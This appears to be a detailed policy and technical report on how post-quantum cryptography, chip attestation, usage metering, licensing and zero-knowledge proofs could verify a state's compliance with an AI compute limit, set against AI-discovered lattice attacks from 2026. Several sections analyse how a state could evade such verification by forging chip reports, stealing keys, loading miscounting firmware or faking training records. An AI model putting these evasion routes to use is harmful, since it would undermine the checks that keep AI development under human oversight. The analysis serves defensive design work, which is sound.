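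In *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Otto (2026) writes that three of Anthropic's other papers increase confidence in unstructured lattices, the kind behind FrodoKEM. CIRG also finds that these papers strengthen the theory. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack for ordinary computers on structured or unstructured lattices. The value of these negative results depends on how hard Anthropic looked, and CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent.

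### What the experts made of it

The experts agree that the attack threatens nothing in use today, but they differ about the future. Anthropic tested the method and concluded that it could not become a real-world threat. Otto reports that Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the mathematics of ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run, but still counts them among "the strongest public key algorithms available". CIRG expects the attack to improve soon and leaves open whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break.

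The computer scientist Scott Aaronson goes furthest, writing in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), hours before the papers came out, that the structured versions of learning with errors "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". He expects the field to fall back on unstructured lattices with larger keys, which he had favoured when NIST made its choice in 2022. He sees no imminent danger, since the attack needs a quantum computer and a huge number of steps, but points out that researchers often reduce such numbers.

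Valsorda calls the result "completely theoretical" and finds it reassuring, because it suggests that the AI companies have examined ML-KEM and ML-DSA closely and that this is the best attack they found. He also notes that the NSA showed no new concern about either algorithm in its advisory two days later.

Valsorda's argument is convincing for 2026, but it gets weaker with time. Models in 2030 will probably be better at breaking cryptography, and since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have paused their research on it, their silence no longer means that they looked and found nothing. Aaronson's statement is too broad for ML-KEM, because the speed-up appears only as the degree grows. But he is asking about the security of structured lattices over decades, which is what matters to state A if it has to keep military records secret for 25 years.

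CIRG's recommendations suit either view. It advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the old algorithms with far fewer resources. It also recommends choosing the highest security level they can support, combining schemes from different branches of mathematics, and making each scheme easy to replace. Choosing a higher security level adds little to the size of the public key. An ML-KEM-1024 public key is 1,568 bytes, only 384 more than an ML-KEM-768 key. Ryan warns against rushing, because a mistake in a hurried change is a bigger risk than the attack.

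### Long-held assumptions that fell in 2026

Cryptographers often cite the age of a problem as evidence that it is hard. In October 2026, three well-known assumptions from theoretical computer science, some of them decades old, were disproved. The best known was the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted with faster algorithms for the logic problem 3-SAT. The other two concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. Researchers had assumed that the work must grow essentially as n² for a list of n numbers and as n³ for a network of n points. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, building on a proof by an internal Anthropic model, lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM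 and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026).

The savings in running time are tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n². For 3-SAT with n variables, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time as 2^O(n log log n/√log n). If we set the constant in the O to 1 and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent for a million variables is still 97% of n. It falls to half of n only at about 10^77 variables. In practice, the savings start at even larger sizes. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) reduces the size at which Anthropic's algorithm starts to save time.

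These refutations should lower confidence in any argument that an assumption is safe because it is old. Researchers had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in hundreds of papers, but most of them were not trying to refute it. The hypotheses were also easier to refute than a cryptographic assumption, because each set an exact lower limit on how fast an algorithm's running time must grow, and any saving in the exponent that persisted for larger inputs was enough to refute it. ML-KEM-768 requires only that breaking keys of one size remains infeasible, so an attack that saves 2% of the work would make no difference.

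The damage within computer science also looks limited. Brunner and colleagues show that most results built on the Exponential Time Hypothesis survive, with slightly weaker bounds, under an older hypothesis that assumes less, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. For one restricted version of 3-SAT, for example, the Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that no algorithm could do substantially better than 2^√n steps. Stearns and Hunt's hypothesis still rules out algorithms that take 2^(n^0.49) steps.

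### Slightly faster attacks on ordinary computers

Attacks on lattice schemes have made similar gains. In September 2026, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Han, Gao and Hu, 2026) described an algorithm for ordinary computers that solves unstructured learning with errors (LWE) in subexponential time when the errors are small. A month later, *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (Gao, Han and Hu, 2026) extended the approach to scaled-up versions of all seven lattice schemes in NIST's third round, including ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FrodoKEM.

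For most of these schemes, including those three, the time and memory grow as about 2^(n/(2 ln ln n)), where n is now the total number of unknowns. This is barely subexponential, because ln ln n rises only from 1.83 for 512 unknowns to 2.63 for a million, which cuts the exponent per unknown by about 30%. Gao and colleagues do not claim any loss of security at the sizes in use. But removing the repeating pattern is not a complete defence, because their algorithm exploits small secrets and errors, which FrodoKEM also has.

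In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) prompted ChatGPT to derive another attack, this one on structured lattices, from the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It would also save work only at astronomical problem sizes.

Designers usually estimate the strength of a structured lattice by treating it as an unstructured one of the same size. *On the Concrete Hardness Gap Between MLWE and LWE* (Ogilvie, 2026) shows that this overestimates the strength at realistic sizes, because an attacker can use the symmetries of the polynomial blocks to speed up some attacks.

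### What a hybrid scheme adds

A hybrid scheme guards against the failure of a single algorithm. In a hybrid key exchange, A and the trusted data centre run two exchanges that use different algorithms, hash the two shared secrets together and use the result as their key. An eavesdropper who learns only one of the secrets cannot calculate the key. In a hybrid signature, a chip signs each report with two algorithms, and B accepts the report only if both signatures are valid.

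The most common hybrid key exchange combines ML-KEM-768 with X25519, the key exchange on Curve25519. X25519 adds only 32 bytes to the public key. The NSA used to advise against hybrids, but Valsorda points out that the agency's December advisory allows this one, apparently because it is the quickest post-quantum option to deploy.

Suppose each of two algorithms has a 10% chance of failing during the agreement. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 10% × 10%, or 1%. Now suppose a single discovery could break both, with probability c. Each algorithm still has a 10% chance of failing overall, so the chance q that it fails for its own reasons satisfies c + (1 − c)q = 10%. A hybrid of the two, which fails only if both do, then fails with probability c + (1 − c)q².

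| Chance of one discovery that breaks both | Chance that the hybrid fails |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10% |

If the two algorithms would fail independently, adding the second cuts the risk to a tenth. If there is a 5% chance of a single discovery that breaks both, adding the second cuts the risk only to about half, so it matters a lot which algorithms A and B combine.

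**ML-KEM with an elliptic curve.** The two share little mathematics, but a large quantum computer would certainly break the curve. If we take the chance of such a machine within ten years as 34%, the higher average from Mosca and Piani's survey, and keep 10% for ML-KEM, the hybrid has a 3.4% chance of failing by then. Within 25 or 30 years the curve will probably be broken, and anyone who recorded the traffic can wait until then to attack it. If the weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026 already affect 256-bit curves, as Valsorda believes, the curve adds even less protection. It still helps if ML-KEM fails early or new software has a bug.

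ML-KEM paired with FrodoKEM would survive an attack that works only on structured lattices, such as an improved version of Anthropic's, but not a fast general method for solving learning with errors. A solution to the dihedral coset problem could provide such a method, and *Beyond LWE* (2026) examines which post-quantum assumptions would then remain. Quantum algorithms for related problems are improving. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) covers moduli with only small prime factors. FrodoKEM's modulus is a power of two, while ML-KEM's is the prime 3,329, so further progress of this kind might affect FrodoKEM first. An earlier quantum algorithm for power-of-two moduli needed far more samples of the problem than anyone knows how to produce from a lattice.

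ML-KEM can be combined with Classic McEliece or HQC, which are both based on error-correcting codes. A single mathematical discovery is then less likely to break both algorithms in the pair. Classic McEliece's very large public key is awkward for a web browser but hardly matters to a state sending terabytes of training records. Of the three combinations, this one suits long-lived secrets best.

Even for two unrelated algorithms, 1% is the best case, because an AI system that is much better at mathematics could break both in the same year, using a different idea for each. Between July and November 2026, Anthropic's models found the lattice result, an attack on HAWK and, according to the New York Times, a weakness in elliptic curves.

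### Ranking the families

The table ranks the post-quantum families by how much their security depends on structure that an attacker might learn to exploit, starting with those that depend on it least.

| Family | Structure an attacker might exploit | Progress against it so far |
|---|---|---|
| SLH-DSA, LMS, XMSS | Only the inner workings of the hash function | Nothing that threatens current hash functions |
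| Classic McEliece | A well-designed code disguised as a random one | A theoretical method for detecting the disguise |
| FrodoKEM | Small secrets and errors | Barely subexponential attacks |
| HQC | A repeating pattern in the code | No comparable result, but less study |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA | Small numbers and polynomial blocks | Quasi-polynomial quantum attack as the degree grows |
| FN-DSA | Larger blocks at a lower rank | The same attack, closer to the sizes where it gains |

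The order in the middle is debatable. Classic McEliece comes second because cryptographers have attacked it since 1978 without finding a much faster way to decrypt its messages, and the standards body ISO adopted it in June 2026. In August 2026, however, four researchers found a quasi-polynomial method for ordinary computers that can tell its disguised codes from random ones. The method does not decrypt messages, but it makes the disguise less convincing. FrodoKEM does not use a disguised code, and a reader who gives more weight to Anthropic's three supporting papers could reasonably put it second.

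HQC's place in the ranking is the least certain. It has faced fewer attacks than ML-KEM, so the lack of progress against its repeating pattern is weaker evidence of security. It ranks above ML-KEM only because the equivalent pattern in ML-KEM has already helped attackers.

The family in the top row works only for signatures, so A has to encrypt its training records using a family from a lower row.

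## Chips that sign reports about their own use

In the compute-limit example, B's accounting relies on signed reports from a million chips that A owns. Some AI chips already sign related reports. NVIDIA, the largest maker, added the feature to its H100 chip for customers who rent computing power and want to hide their data and code from the company that runs the servers. B would be in a similar position because it needs evidence from machines its rival controls. But today's reports cover a chip's firmware and settings, not how long it has worked.

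### One attestation from start to finish

According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA gives each H100 its own key pair during manufacture, burns the private key into fuses that nobody can reset, keeps the public key, and destroys all other copies of the private key. B cannot confirm this. If the maker is in A's country, A may have obtained copies and could sign false reports. If the maker is in B's country, A may fear that B will forge evidence against it.

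NVIDIA also signs a certificate for each chip to confirm that the chip's public key belongs to a genuine product. Intermediate keys link these certificates to the company's root key. For the security modules in its GB200 switches, for example, NVIDIA uses a root key to certify an intermediate key at headquarters, which certifies keys at the factories, which certify individual devices. A verifier who has the public root key can check each signature in the chain.

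When the chip starts, secure boot checks that NVIDIA signed the firmware before running it. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study, a boot processor checks the firmware of a management processor, which then checks and starts a security processor. Only the security processor can read the fused identity key. According to NVIDIA's patents, the security processor also writes the attestation reports, but according to a company presentation, the boot processor writes them. The researchers could not determine which is correct because NVIDIA does not publish this part of the design.

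Secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, and NVIDIA fuses just a hash of that key into its BlueField network processors. The chip does not need to hold a secret, as Ruiloba Portilla (2025) points out in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*. Attestation is harder to protect because the chip must hold a private key that its owner cannot read.

An old version of the firmware with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so B also needs to know which version is running. The chip therefore measures its firmware by hashing each piece and storing the result. To add a measurement m to a stored value M, the hardware replaces M with the hash of M and m together. Code that runs later can add to this record but cannot erase earlier measurements.

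At every full reset, the chip also derives a separate attestation key and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for it. B then sends the chip a nonce, a random number of at least 128 bits. The chip puts the nonce and its measurements into a report and signs the report with the attestation key. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the checks that follow, including these:

1. The report contains B's nonce, so A cannot be replaying an old report.
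2. The certificates lead back to NVIDIA's root key, and all of them are still valid.
3. The signature on the report matches the attestation key.
4. The measurements match the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that version of the firmware and driver.
5. Secure boot is on and the debugging functions are off.

NVIDIA runs these checks as an online service. B could run them itself, though Nertney warns that an offline verifier may miss recent revocations, which are notices that a certificate is no longer valid.

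If every check passes, B knows that a genuine chip is running approved firmware. To learn which program the chip is running, B also needs a report from the server's main processor (CPU), which loads the program. NVIDIA's service checks the two reports together, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, and Intel offers a similar combined check.

Attestation usually happens only once, when a program starts. To check the compute limit, B would need firmware that counts the computation and signs new reports for as long as the chip runs. The protected mode slows A's chips only slightly. In NVIDIA's own test on its newer Blackwell Ultra chips, it reduced throughput by 1% to 7.5%.

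### The algorithms in current products

The CPU's report comes from a feature called TDX on Intel processors and SEV-SNP on AMD processors. The table shows the signature algorithms in the makers' specifications and verification software.

| Product | Maker's root key | Chip's identity key | Signature on the report | 256-bit curve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | P-384 | P-384 | P-384 | No |
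| Intel Xeon with TDX | P-256 | P-256 | P-256 | **Yes, at every step** |
| AMD EPYC with SEV-SNP | RSA-4096 | P-384 | P-384 | No |

NVIDIA also uses P-384 in the switch trays of its GB200 systems, where an NVIDIA table updated in March 2026 lists it as the only signature algorithm for measurements. The H100 paper does not name the signature algorithm that secure boot uses to verify firmware.

The weakest signature in an AI server may therefore be the CPU's. NVIDIA ran its Blackwell test on a server with Intel's TDX, so this combination is realistic. If the weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026 do affect 256-bit curves, A could forge the Intel report. B would then believe the approved counting program was running when A had loaded a different one. The NVIDIA chip's report would still be genuine, but it covers only the chip's firmware and settings.

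B could insist on AMD processors, which would avoid the 256-bit curve but not the threat from quantum computers. Shor's algorithm breaks every signature in the table, and the longer keys would not slow it down much.

### Post-quantum support so far

Chip makers have started their move to post-quantum signatures with firmware. NVIDIA uses a hybrid of post-quantum and traditional signatures for secure boot and firmware updates, according to the manual for its ConnectX-9 network card, though the manual's section on post-quantum cryptography contains only "TBD".

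The same card's attestation reports are less well protected. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the ConnectX-9 among the devices that use SPDM 1.1, a standard protocol for sending measurements. The guide's previous edition, NVIDIA (2025), gives P-384 as the signature algorithm. An attacker who broke only P-384 could forge the card's reports but not load false firmware onto it.

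According to Intel's *Securing the Future*, the company added its first post-quantum features in 2023, when it began using quantum-resistant checks on microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. Intel is also introducing firmware signatures that meet the NSA's post-quantum rules, and it promises full post-quantum support across all new platforms by 2030. A server bought in 2029 and kept for six years could still lack full support in 2035.

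AMD announced post-quantum features in 2024 for its Spartan UltraScale+ chips, which are programmable circuits, not AI processors. It also co-founded Caliptra with Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into their products.

The open standards are ahead of most products in supporting post-quantum cryptography. Caliptra added ML-DSA alongside P-384 in version 2.0, so a chip built with it can sign its measurements with both. SPDM 1.4, published in 2025, supports ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. The specification for TPMs, which are separate security modules that store keys and measurements, adds ML-KEM and ML-DSA in version 1.85. NVIDIA's devices would need SPDM 1.4, or something equivalent, before they could sign standard post-quantum reports.

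Protecting firmware signatures first makes sense for ordinary customers, because a forged one can let an attacker take over a machine. But for B's accounting, the signature on the report matters at least as much, and the makers have made less progress on it.

### Counting hours and checking locations

One use of these signatures is usage metering, which B relies on in the compute-limit example. Firmware counts a chip's working hours or operations, and the chip signs the total. NVIDIA turns off the H100's performance counters in protected mode because detailed counts could reveal what a customer's program is doing. A usage meter's counts would have to be too coarse to reveal this.

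Metering depends on the identity key in each chip. If A could forge signatures with those keys, B would still know how many chips its inspectors had counted and could still re-run samples of A's declared work. But B would no longer know whether the chips A reported as idle were really idle, and those are the chips A would use to hide a forbidden run.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a challenge and timing the reply. If a signed reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, whatever sent it is at most 600 kilometres away, since light travels 300 kilometres per millisecond and the signal must travel both ways. With several servers, B can narrow down the area. Ruiloba Portilla finds that none of the proposed methods for checking location is mature, and Scher and Thiergart expect these methods to need chips with better protection against tampering.

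The distance limit would still hold after a break in the cryptography, because no advance in mathematics can make a signal travel faster than light. But B relies on the chip's identity key to know that the reply came from the right chip. If A could forge the chip's signature, it could move the chip anywhere and leave an ordinary computer near the server to answer in its place.

Slow signatures make it harder to estimate a chip's distance from its reply time. A small security processor computing a million hashes a second would take two seconds to sign with SLH-DSA-128s, and light travels 600,000 kilometres in that time. The chip could instead commit to some random bits in advance, combine them with the server's challenge to reply immediately, and sign a record of the exchange afterwards. The server would time only the immediate reply, so the time spent signing would not affect the measurement.

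### Licences that expire

With offline licensing, a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid licence. Each licence covers a fixed period or amount of computation, and the owner must request a new one before it runs out. The chip does not need an internet connection, because a technician can bring the licence on a memory stick. To prevent reuse, each licence identifies one chip and includes a number that must be higher than the previous licence's.

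With licensing, the chip checks the signature on each licence. It stores the public key of the licensing authority, perhaps a joint body of A and B, which signs licences with the private key. If A could forge that signature, it could license as many of its chips as it liked. B would then lose the limit on A's chip use, whereas if metering failed, B would lose only its evidence of that use. B might not notice the forgery for years, because A could keep applying for real licences to avoid suspicion.

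A would take a risk of its own by accepting such chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that a bloc designing the licensing mechanism for its rival's chips could build in flaws and use them to restrict those chips unexpectedly.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Aarne and Petrie's own proposal, FlexHEG, combines reporting and enforcement. Each AI chip would sit next to a "guarantee processor" that produces verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. The processor might, for example, save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it can exchange data with. A secure enclosure would protect both, and in some designs an attempt to open the enclosure would destroy the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips.

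The guarantee processor signs its claims with its own key. If A could forge that signature, B would lose the same evidence as with metering, and any finer detail, such as whether a chip's memory matched the declared work. FlexHEG also relies on the keys that approve new rules for the processor to enforce. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring several approvers to agree to each update, so that no state can abuse the system alone. This protects against a dishonest approver, but if all the approvers use the same signature algorithm, someone who breaks it can forge all their approvals and replace the rules with ones that permit everything.

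For rivals that cannot agree on a single design, Aarne and Petrie suggest two security processors, one from each bloc, whose outputs must match. This might raise the total cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. The second processor is meant to block hidden backdoors in the first. It could also guard against a mathematical break if one processor signed with ML-DSA and the other with SLH-DSA, since together they would form a hybrid signature.

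### One chip's key, the root key and the firmware key

Suppose A wants to hide the work of 8,000 chips, which would be enough for a forbidden run in the compute-limit example. How much A has to break depends on which key it attacks.

| Key | Keys A has to break | What A can then do | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip's identity key | 8,000 | Sign false reports for those chips | Evidence from outside the chips, such as power use |
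| The maker's root key | 1 | Pass off dummies as genuine chips | A list of genuine public keys made before the break |
| The firmware-signing key | 1 | Load firmware that miscounts | A hash of the firmware, recorded before the firmware runs |

A has to break each chip's identity key separately, but only once, because A can then use that key to certify new attestation keys for as long as the chip is in use. Google's hypothetical quantum computer, enlarged to attack P-384, would take about an hour per key if the time grew in proportion to the number of operations, so breaking all 8,000 keys would take almost a year.

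The root key would let A create certificates for chips that do not exist. A could fill 8,000 slots in its racks with dummies, generate and certify a key for each, and have them all report that they were idle while the genuine chips worked at a secret site. B can prevent this if it already has the public keys of all the genuine chips, because the dummies' keys would not be among them. NVIDIA keeps the public key of each H100, so it could supply such a list.

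A could use the **firmware-signing key** to load false firmware onto genuine chips, which would then sign false totals with their identity keys. B might notice, depending on how the chip measures its firmware. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes six levels of certificates in the ConnectX-9. The chip creates the last two each time it starts, and they contain hashes of the first replaceable code and of the main firmware. If permanent hardware creates the certificate for the first replaceable code, false code at that stage cannot remove its own hash, and B would see that the hash was not on the approved list.

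On NVIDIA's AI chips, the code that assembles the report is itself firmware. If A replaced that code, it might be able to report the old, approved measurements, unless permanent hardware had already recorded the change. For licences, A would not have to falsify a report, because the false firmware could skip the licence check.

The root key and the firmware-signing key should therefore use the strongest signatures. They also sign far less often than the chips do, so large or slow signatures such as SLH-DSA would add little overhead.

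### Physical tampering

A may not need to break any mathematics, because it owns the chips and can work on them in a laboratory for years. Nertney says the H100 is designed to resist "basic physical attacks", such as devices that listen in on the connection between the CPU and the AI chip, but not sophisticated ones. Aarne and Petrie expect commercial designs in general to fall short, because makers hurry to release new chips and buyers cannot easily judge how secure the chips are. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state. Researchers have already extracted attestation keys from secure hardware in use today.

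NVIDIA says attestation ensures that its newest platform, Vera Rubin, is "tamper-proof". Attestation can reveal altered firmware, but a report signed with a stolen key passes every check.

In the early years of an agreement that starts in 2027 with current chips, tampering is a more likely failure than a break of P-384, because tampering has worked in the laboratory and no public attack on P-384 exists. It would make little sense for B to insist on post-quantum signatures but accept chips whose keys A could read out.

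The weakness of physical attacks is that A has to repeat them for every chip whose work it wants to hide, because NVIDIA gives each H100 a different identity key. If a skilled technician could extract one key a day, 32 technicians could extract 8,000 in a working year. A state could easily afford that. It would be harder to remove thousands of chips from monitored data centres and put them back without anyone involved talking.

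B can also inspect chips for damage. If A has tampered with 8,000 chips out of a million and B's inspectors examine 500 at random, there is a 98% chance that they examine at least one of the tampered chips. If they recognise tampering only half the time, they still have an 87% chance of finding a case. These figures assume that A cannot predict which chips B will pick and that each attack leaves some sign. A good enclosure is useful partly because it makes it harder to attack a chip without leaving a sign.

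### Why a mathematical break is different

Someone who breaks the signature algorithm can forge reports using only the public key, which in the example is in B's registry and in the certificate that comes with every report. The attacker does not have to touch the chip or be in the same country, so cameras, seals and enclosures would not prevent this, and B's inspectors would find all million chips intact if they examined them.

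The forged reports would show nothing unusual either, because the forger has the chip's private key and can produce equally valid signatures. B could discover the forgery only by comparing the reports with other evidence, such as the results of its own inspections.

A break also exposes every chip that uses the algorithm, whoever made it. NVIDIA and AMD both sign their reports with P-384, so a break of that curve would affect both at once. Other failures can also spread widely, but only within one maker's chips or one family of chips. For example, a spy might copy a maker's firmware-signing key, or researchers might find a flaw in boot code that nobody can change. After a break, A would still have to pay for the computation to recover each identity key. If each key took a day or cost millions of dollars, most could stay safe for a while.

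Physically stealing signing keys from the chips would mainly help A, because A has them. But anyone who knew how to break the signatures mathematically, including B or a third state that wanted the agreement to fail, could forge a report of A carrying out a forbidden run. A's honest denial would sound the same as a false one. B's genuine evidence of a violation would also lose its force, since A could claim that B had forged it.

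B needs protection against both kinds of attack. An attacker who calculates the private key doesn't have to open the enclosure, and ML-DSA doesn't help once someone has read the key out of the chip. The makers have to build much of each protection into the hardware before the chips leave the factory.

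## Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs about training runs

A chip's signed reports can show B how long it ran and which program, but not whether A describes the job accurately. A might say that a thousand chips were used in March to train a small translation model when they were working on something much larger. To catch this, B needs a training record that A fixed before knowing which part B would examine, and a way to test the record without reading A's secrets.

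### Committing to a run while it happens

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that uses hashes, random inspections and a small trusted data centre. In the compute-limit example, it would work roughly like this:

1. Before a run starts, A's developer hashes the training data and settings, and the chips log the hash.
2. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at regular intervals. At random moments, each chip's firmware also hashes the part of the weights in the chip's memory and stores the hash where only the firmware can write.
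3. B's inspectors pick chips at random and read these hashes. For each one, A must produce the hashes of a training record that explains it.
4. A loads the real data, settings and checkpoints into the trusted data centre, which has no outside connection. Software there checks that they match the hashes, re-runs a few segments between neighbouring checkpoints, and compares the results with what A recorded.

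The chips take their snapshots at random moments so that A cannot load harmless weights just before each one. A also has to open its commitments inside the data centre so that the software can measure how far the re-run weights are from A's. B cannot compare hashes instead, because small differences in hardware mean that two runs of the same steps never give exactly the same weights.

B would need to inspect only about 25 chips a month, out of a million, for a 90% chance of catching a run of twice the limit within a month of its end. This estimate uses Shavit's formula and assumes that each chip takes a snapshot about every ten days. The second half of such a run would occupy almost a tenth of A's chips if it were squeezed into a month. A slower run would occupy fewer chips, but B would have more months to find one of them.

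The scheme can also work with little public-key cryptography. An inspector who reads a hash directly from the chip doesn't have to trust a signature on it, though B still relies on the firmware-signing key to know that honest firmware made the hash. Shavit also allows chips to send their hashes to a server, which would save inspectors travel but make trust in each hash depend on the chip's signature.

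### Catching a false record

A could still commit to a record of a run that never happened. For example, it could work backwards from the finished weights, inventing data that seem to lead to them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) blocks this by tying the run's randomness to its data. A hashes every item in the dataset, joins these hashes to a 32-bit number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single item changes both, so A cannot tailor an item to the weights the model will have when training reaches it.

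Choi and colleagues also found that a model does unusually well on data it has just trained on. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. For each segment of data, the effect was strongest at the checkpoint right after it. If A invents checkpoints or joins the records of two different runs, this pattern breaks. Testing 1% of the data is enough to detect the pattern and takes about 1.3% of the computation used for the original run. B would re-run only the segments that look suspicious.

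These tests would miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments. The seed also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, an important part of training current models, because the data don't exist until the model generates them. Choi and colleagues call their tests heuristic, meaning that nobody has proved them secure. Over the next few years, a new way of faking records is probably a bigger danger to this kind of verification than a quantum computer.

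### Hiding and binding

A commitment is hiding if B cannot learn the record from it, and binding if A cannot open it to a different record. No ordinary commitment, in which A sends B a value and later opens it, can have both properties against parties with unlimited computing power.

If the hiding is unconditional, the value B holds must fit every possible record, because otherwise B could rule some out by trying everything. With unlimited computing power, A could then find a random number that opens the value to a false record. If the value fits only one record, A cannot cheat, but B can find the record by trying them all.

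A hash commitment is binding only if finding a false opening is too hard for A. False openings exist because there are far more possible records than hashes. Hiding depends on the length of the random number that A hashes with the record. If that number has 512 bits and the hash function behaves like a random one, each possible record matches a 256-bit hash for about 2^256 different random numbers, so B would learn almost nothing about the record even with unlimited computing power. With only 256 random bits, each record matches for about one random number on average. Many match for none, so B, with the same computing power, could rule out more than a third of the false records.

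Old hash commitments would probably remain secure if someone found a way to make collisions. To exploit a collision, A must prepare both records before it commits, so a method found in 2037 would not help it replace the record behind an honest commitment from 2027. To replace that record, A would need a false one that matches a hash already in B's files, which is still infeasible even with MD5. But if A already had a secret method in 2027, it could have prepared pairs of records with the same hash before committing.

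### Pedersen commitments

Torben Pedersen described a commitment in 1991 that hides the committed number unconditionally. It uses two public points on an elliptic curve, G and H, and nobody should know how many copies of G add up to H. To commit to a number m, A picks a random number r and sends B the sum of m copies of G and r copies of H.

In a toy group of seven points, suppose that H is three copies of G, and A commits to 2 using r = 1. The result is five copies of G. B cannot tell which number A chose, however much computing power it has, because every number fits with some value of r: 0 fits with r = 4, for example, and 3 fits with r = 3. But if A knows that H is three copies of G, it can calculate these alternatives and open the commitment to any number it likes.

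To learn this, A has to calculate only one discrete logarithm, which breaks every commitment that uses the same two points.

Pedersen commitments are attractive because they can be added. If A commits to the number of operations in each job, B can add up the commitments, and A can open the total without revealing the individual numbers. A would also have to prove that none of the numbers is negative. Hash commitments cannot be added, but they remain secure if elliptic curves are broken, and with a long random number included in the hash, they hide the committed value almost as well. They are the better choice for training records, which A may not open for years.

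The cryptocurrency Zcash uses elliptic-curve commitments to hide who owns its coins. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that, according to Zcash's developers, replacing its proof system with a quantum-safe one would not have been enough, because an attacker who can calculate discrete logarithms could still open the old commitments falsely and spend coins that never existed. In July 2026 Zcash therefore introduced a new coin format that should let owners recover their coins after such an attack. A and B would face the same problem if they upgraded their proofs but kept Pedersen commitments.

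### How a short proof can cover a long calculation

Most modern zero-knowledge proof systems turn the calculation into polynomials and check them at random points. For example, if we count in remainders after division by 97, the polynomials x² + 3x + 5 and x² + 4x + 1 are equal only at x = 4. If B picks one of the 97 possible values at random, it notices the difference 96 times out of 97.

In a real proof, each step of the calculation becomes an equation, such as "this output is the product of these two inputs". The system combines all the equations into one identity between polynomials. If any step is false, the two sides are different polynomials, which differ at almost every point. With a billion steps and numbers of about 254 bits, the chance that a check at a random point misses the error is less than one in 2^200.

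A must fix its polynomials before it learns the point, or it could choose ones that happen to agree there. It does this with a commitment, and the type of commitment largely determines whether a quantum computer could forge the proof.

### Pairing-based proofs

Groth16, which Jens Groth published in 2016, hides the evaluation point from the prover. During a setup, someone picks a secret number and multiplies a curve point G separately by that number, its square, its cube and so on. They publish the results and delete the number. A can combine the published points to evaluate its polynomials at the secret number without knowing it, and a pairing lets B check the multiplications. Groth16 uses a few more secrets of this kind. The proof is three curve points, or 128 bytes on the popular curve BN254, however long the calculation was.

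Anyone who knows the secret can prove false statements. If the secret is 4 in the example above, a cheater can pass off one polynomial as the other, because both equal 33 at 4. Projects usually run the setup as a ceremony in which many people each contribute part of the secret, which stays unknown as long as at least one of them deletes their part. A and B could each contribute a part.

A ceremony does not protect against a later break, because the secret number is the discrete logarithm of a published point. In what Babbush and colleagues call an "on-setup" attack, the attacker uses a quantum computer once to recover the secret, then forges as many proofs as it wants on ordinary computers. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, BN254 may be weak too, and the attacker might not need a quantum computer.

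A's secrets would be safe in either case. Groth16 proofs hide the record unconditionally if the setup was honest, so a later break lets the attacker forge new proofs but reveals nothing about the records behind old ones.

Some systems, including Bulletproofs and Halo 2, need no setup secret but still depend on discrete logarithms to prevent forgery. Ivezic reports an analysis by the cryptologist Andreas Renz, who finds that some proof systems are much easier to make quantum-resistant than others. In PLONK, designers can replace the elliptic-curve commitment with a hash-based one and keep the rest of the mathematics. In Groth16 and Halo 2, the curve is part of the checking procedure, so designers would have to start from scratch.

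### Hash-based proofs

Eli Ben-Sasson and three colleagues introduced STARKs in 2018. These proofs rely only on hash functions, so they need no setup secret and are not vulnerable to Shor's algorithm. A evaluates its polynomials at many points, arranges the values in a Merkle tree, and sends B the root. B then picks random positions, and A reveals the values there, along with the hashes that link them to the root.

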